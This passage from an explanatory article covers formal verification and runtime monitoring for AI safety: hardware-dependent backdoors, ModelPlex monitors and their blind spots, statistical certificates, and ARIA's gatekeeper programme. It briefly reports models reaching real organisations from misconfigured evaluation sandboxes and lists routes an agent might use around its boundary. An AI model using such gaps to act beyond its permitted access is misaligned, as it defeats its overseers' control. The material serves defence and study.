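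One could also verify the code that runs the network, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Fixing the arithmetic

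Even a proof that covers rounding applies only to the arithmetic it describes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different types of graphics processor may add numbers in different orders. A program that nominally uses 32-bit numbers may also round its inputs to a shorter format unless somebody switches this off. Murray mentions attacks that exploit such differences with a backdoor that activates only on computers with a particular order of addition or precision. A developer who verifies a network on one machine and deploys it on another could miss the backdoor.

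The developer can instead design the network so that these differences don't matter. Suppose every weight and every unit's output is a multiple of 0.01. Then any exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.0001. If the hardware's error is always below 0.00005, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact answer on any machine. Jia and Rinard suggest this approach, but note that researchers have studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

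In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several Nvidia processors round and add in matrix multiplication, and reproduced the results exactly on an ordinary processor. An auditor can use this to check what a deployed network computed for a given input. It also gives verifiers an exact description of the arithmetic, though it doesn't extend a proof to inputs that nobody has run.

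### Monitoring the world model

A network can compute exactly what the proof assumes and still crash a vehicle if the road is wetter than the model allows. *ModelPlex*, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks the model while the system runs. It starts from a model that engineers have proved safe in a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, and derives a formula that compares the measurements before and after each step. It also proves that any step satisfying the formula is possible in the model.

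For the vehicle that approaches a wall, the model allows a step from distance d and speed v to distance d⁺ and speed v⁺ under acceleration u if

v⁺ = v + uT and d⁺ = d − vT − ½uT².

As long as every step passes the monitor's check, the whole history is a possible run of the model. The safety proof covers all such runs, so the vehicle has been safe so far. A practical monitor needs a tolerance for measurement error, and the safety proof must cover that tolerance. A separate check compares each action the controller proposes with the rule before the vehicle carries it out.

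The monitor can check the environment only after the step, which may be too late. Suppose the vehicle is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and starts to brake. The model assumes braking of 5 m/s², which would stop it in 10 m, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². After half a second the speed is 8 m/s instead of the predicted 7.5, so the monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle is now 6 m from the wall but needs 8 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

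Once a step has failed the check, the original proof no longer applies, and any remaining guarantee has to come from a weaker model that still holds. If the engineer has also proved the braking rule for any deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the vehicle is safe as long as it starts to brake from 10 m/s with at least 12.5 m to spare. It can keep that distance all the time, which means driving somewhat slower, or it can test its brakes early. Half a second of full braking at 40 m would reveal the wet road with 35.5 m left, and the vehicle could then switch to the more cautious rule. ModelPlex supports this kind of planning with a third check, which requires the next state to be safe even if the environment departs from the model by a stated amount until the following check.

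The fallback controller and the main controller can get in each other's way. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that used ModelPlex to build a verified fallback controller for vehicles, which takes over when only a particular action can prevent a collision. The researchers recognized that interference between the two controllers could keep the vehicle from reaching its goal, and went on to study how to verify the neural network directly.

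A monitor also checks only the variables in the model. If the model contains no pedestrians and one steps out between the vehicle and the wall, every step of the vehicle's motion still passes the monitor's check.

### Proofs that depend on what a camera sees

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that its sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path. A proof that the car brakes for every pedestrian in its path would not have helped, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

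One way to account for a sensor's error in a proof is to assume a maximum error, like the 1.5 m allowed for the distance sensor earlier, and prove that the system is safe for every error up to that limit. For a camera, somebody then has to show that the error stays within the limit for every image the camera could take, but nobody can write down that set of images as ranges of pixel values.

Researchers have therefore trained a second network to generate the images. It takes the true position and a few numbers for variations such as lighting, and produces the picture the camera would see. A verifier can then treat the two networks as one, with the true position as its input. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues used this method to analyze a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition uses the same method to check whether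 a network correctly estimates the distance to an obstacle. Its image generators take five inputs, and three tools solved the benchmark completely.

The generator's small number of inputs makes such proofs feasible, but they cover only images the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce images with snow on the lens, the proof does not cover that case. Showing that the generator covers every image a real camera will capture is as hard as the original problem, so developers usually have to estimate the error rate from samples.

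### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose a developer runs the whole system 3,000 times, camera included, in conditions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and sees no failures. The calculation that gave 299 trials for a failure rate of 1% also works in reverse. Such a record has a 5% probability when the true failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%.

The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation needs no information about the network, the camera or the physics.

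The test runs support the claimed 0.1% limit on the failure rate only if they are independent, and only for the distribution they came from. If 1% of the 3,000 runs were in fog, only about 30 tested the system in fog. The results are compatible with a system that fails in 10% of foggy runs and never otherwise. In a place where 20% of runs are foggy, that system would fail 2% of the time, 20 times the claimed limit. A developer who expects to deploy the system in such places should test it separately in fog.

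*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this kind of test into training. The method derives a small region of starting states mathematically from a simplified model and trains a policy to be safe there. It then enlarges the region step by step, testing the policy on random starting states and disturbances. The result is a certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of breaking a safety limit or missing a stated performance level is at most ε.

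The final region was 6 times larger than the mathematically certified one for balancing a pole on a cart and 224 times larger for a quadrotor. But its guarantee is statistical, allowing failures at a rate of up to ε and covering only runs of limited length, whereas the mathematical certificate allows no failures if its modelling assumptions hold. Curcio and colleagues also used the policies to fly and drive real hardware, and the policies outperformed the alternatives. This is good evidence that the simulator was adequate for those machines, but the certificate covers only simulated scenarios.

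Repeated testing can weaken the claim. In the kind of loop that Curcio and colleagues build on, a policy that fails a test is trained further and tested again. If training produced 20 policies in a row with failure rates just above 0.1%, and each had to pass 3,000 new runs, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. To keep the overall chance of a wrong certificate below 5% in 20 attempts, the developer can demand 99.75% confidence each time, which takes about 6,000 runs per attempt. Runs of an earlier policy cannot count towards the total because, as Marzari and colleagues emphasize, a policy affects which states it encounters.

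### Routes around the boundary

The theorem about PocketFlow assumes that the agent can affect the world only through actions the framework checks. Whether this is true depends on network settings, passwords and installed software, so a configuration error can make it false even if the verified code is unchanged. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during evaluations that were meant to be isolated but were misconfigured.

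A developer can test the assumption without the model by running an ordinary script in the agent's place, with the agent's permissions. The script tries every route that is supposed to be closed, such as opening a connection to an outside server, reading a stored password or calling the payment service directly. Each attempt should fail, and the developer should repeat the test after every change to the configuration. The test finds only routes that somebody thought to try, so it is safer to block all connections by default and open only those the agent needs. It is also safer to keep the bank's password in the gate, so that an agent that finds another route still cannot pay anyone.

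### Whether proofs can reach the physical and social world

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can extend beyond systems with a few measurable quantities. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so a proof could constrain systems far more capable than the people who built them. An AI could find the proof, and people would need to trust only a short program that checks it. They propose hardware that runs code only if there is a proof that the code meets its specification. They also want AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

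Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider range of guarantees in their 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. The world model can be probabilistic and include uncertainty about its own accuracy, and the guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm.

Andrew Dickson argues against strong versions of these claims in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as well as the model describes it. He thinks the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are too complex to model precisely enough because they depend on the details of living cells and human behaviour. Even with a perfect model, a proof about a particular situation would need accurate measurements of its starting state, which nobody could collect at that scale. He does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon enough.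 He adds that nobody can verify a physical machine once and rely on the result afterwards, as they can with software, because somebody may have altered the machine since.

Nora Ammann, who has worked on guaranteed safe AI at the British research agency ARIA, answered such criticisms in 2025. She says supporters agree that a guarantee is relative to a model, but that the model need not be complete or exact. It can overstate the dangers, cover only what matters for a particular task, and come with monitors that switch to a safe fallback when its predictions fail. Omohundro addresses the complexity problem by proving properties of machines whose design engineers control. For example, a machine that makes DNA could refuse any order without an approved signature, and engineers could prove that it does so without modeling disease.

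This reply seems convincing for systems in which caution interferes little with the task. The vehicle could still do its job after allowing for a wet road, which added 2.5 m to its stopping distance. There is no comparable allowance for a message to a person. A model that includes every way someone might react to a message includes terrible reactions to harmless messages, so the only provably safe agent would send nothing. For the DNA machine, the proof covers the signature check, but people must still decide which orders to approve and make sure nobody has tampered with the machine. Dickson's objections apply to both steps.

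### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It aims to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI control something such as part of an electricity grid only within limits that a proof supports. Under the original plan, some teams would build languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, others would train AI to do most of that writing, and the rest would try the results in real industries.

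In late 2025 the programme shifted its focus from training its own specialized AI to the tools, because general-purpose models were rapidly improving at formal mathematics. By then its teams had mainly produced theory, prototype software and studies of possible applications. This work could not settle the argument with Dickson, which depends on whether a gatekeeper's world model stays accurate, or fails safely, once real equipment depends on it.
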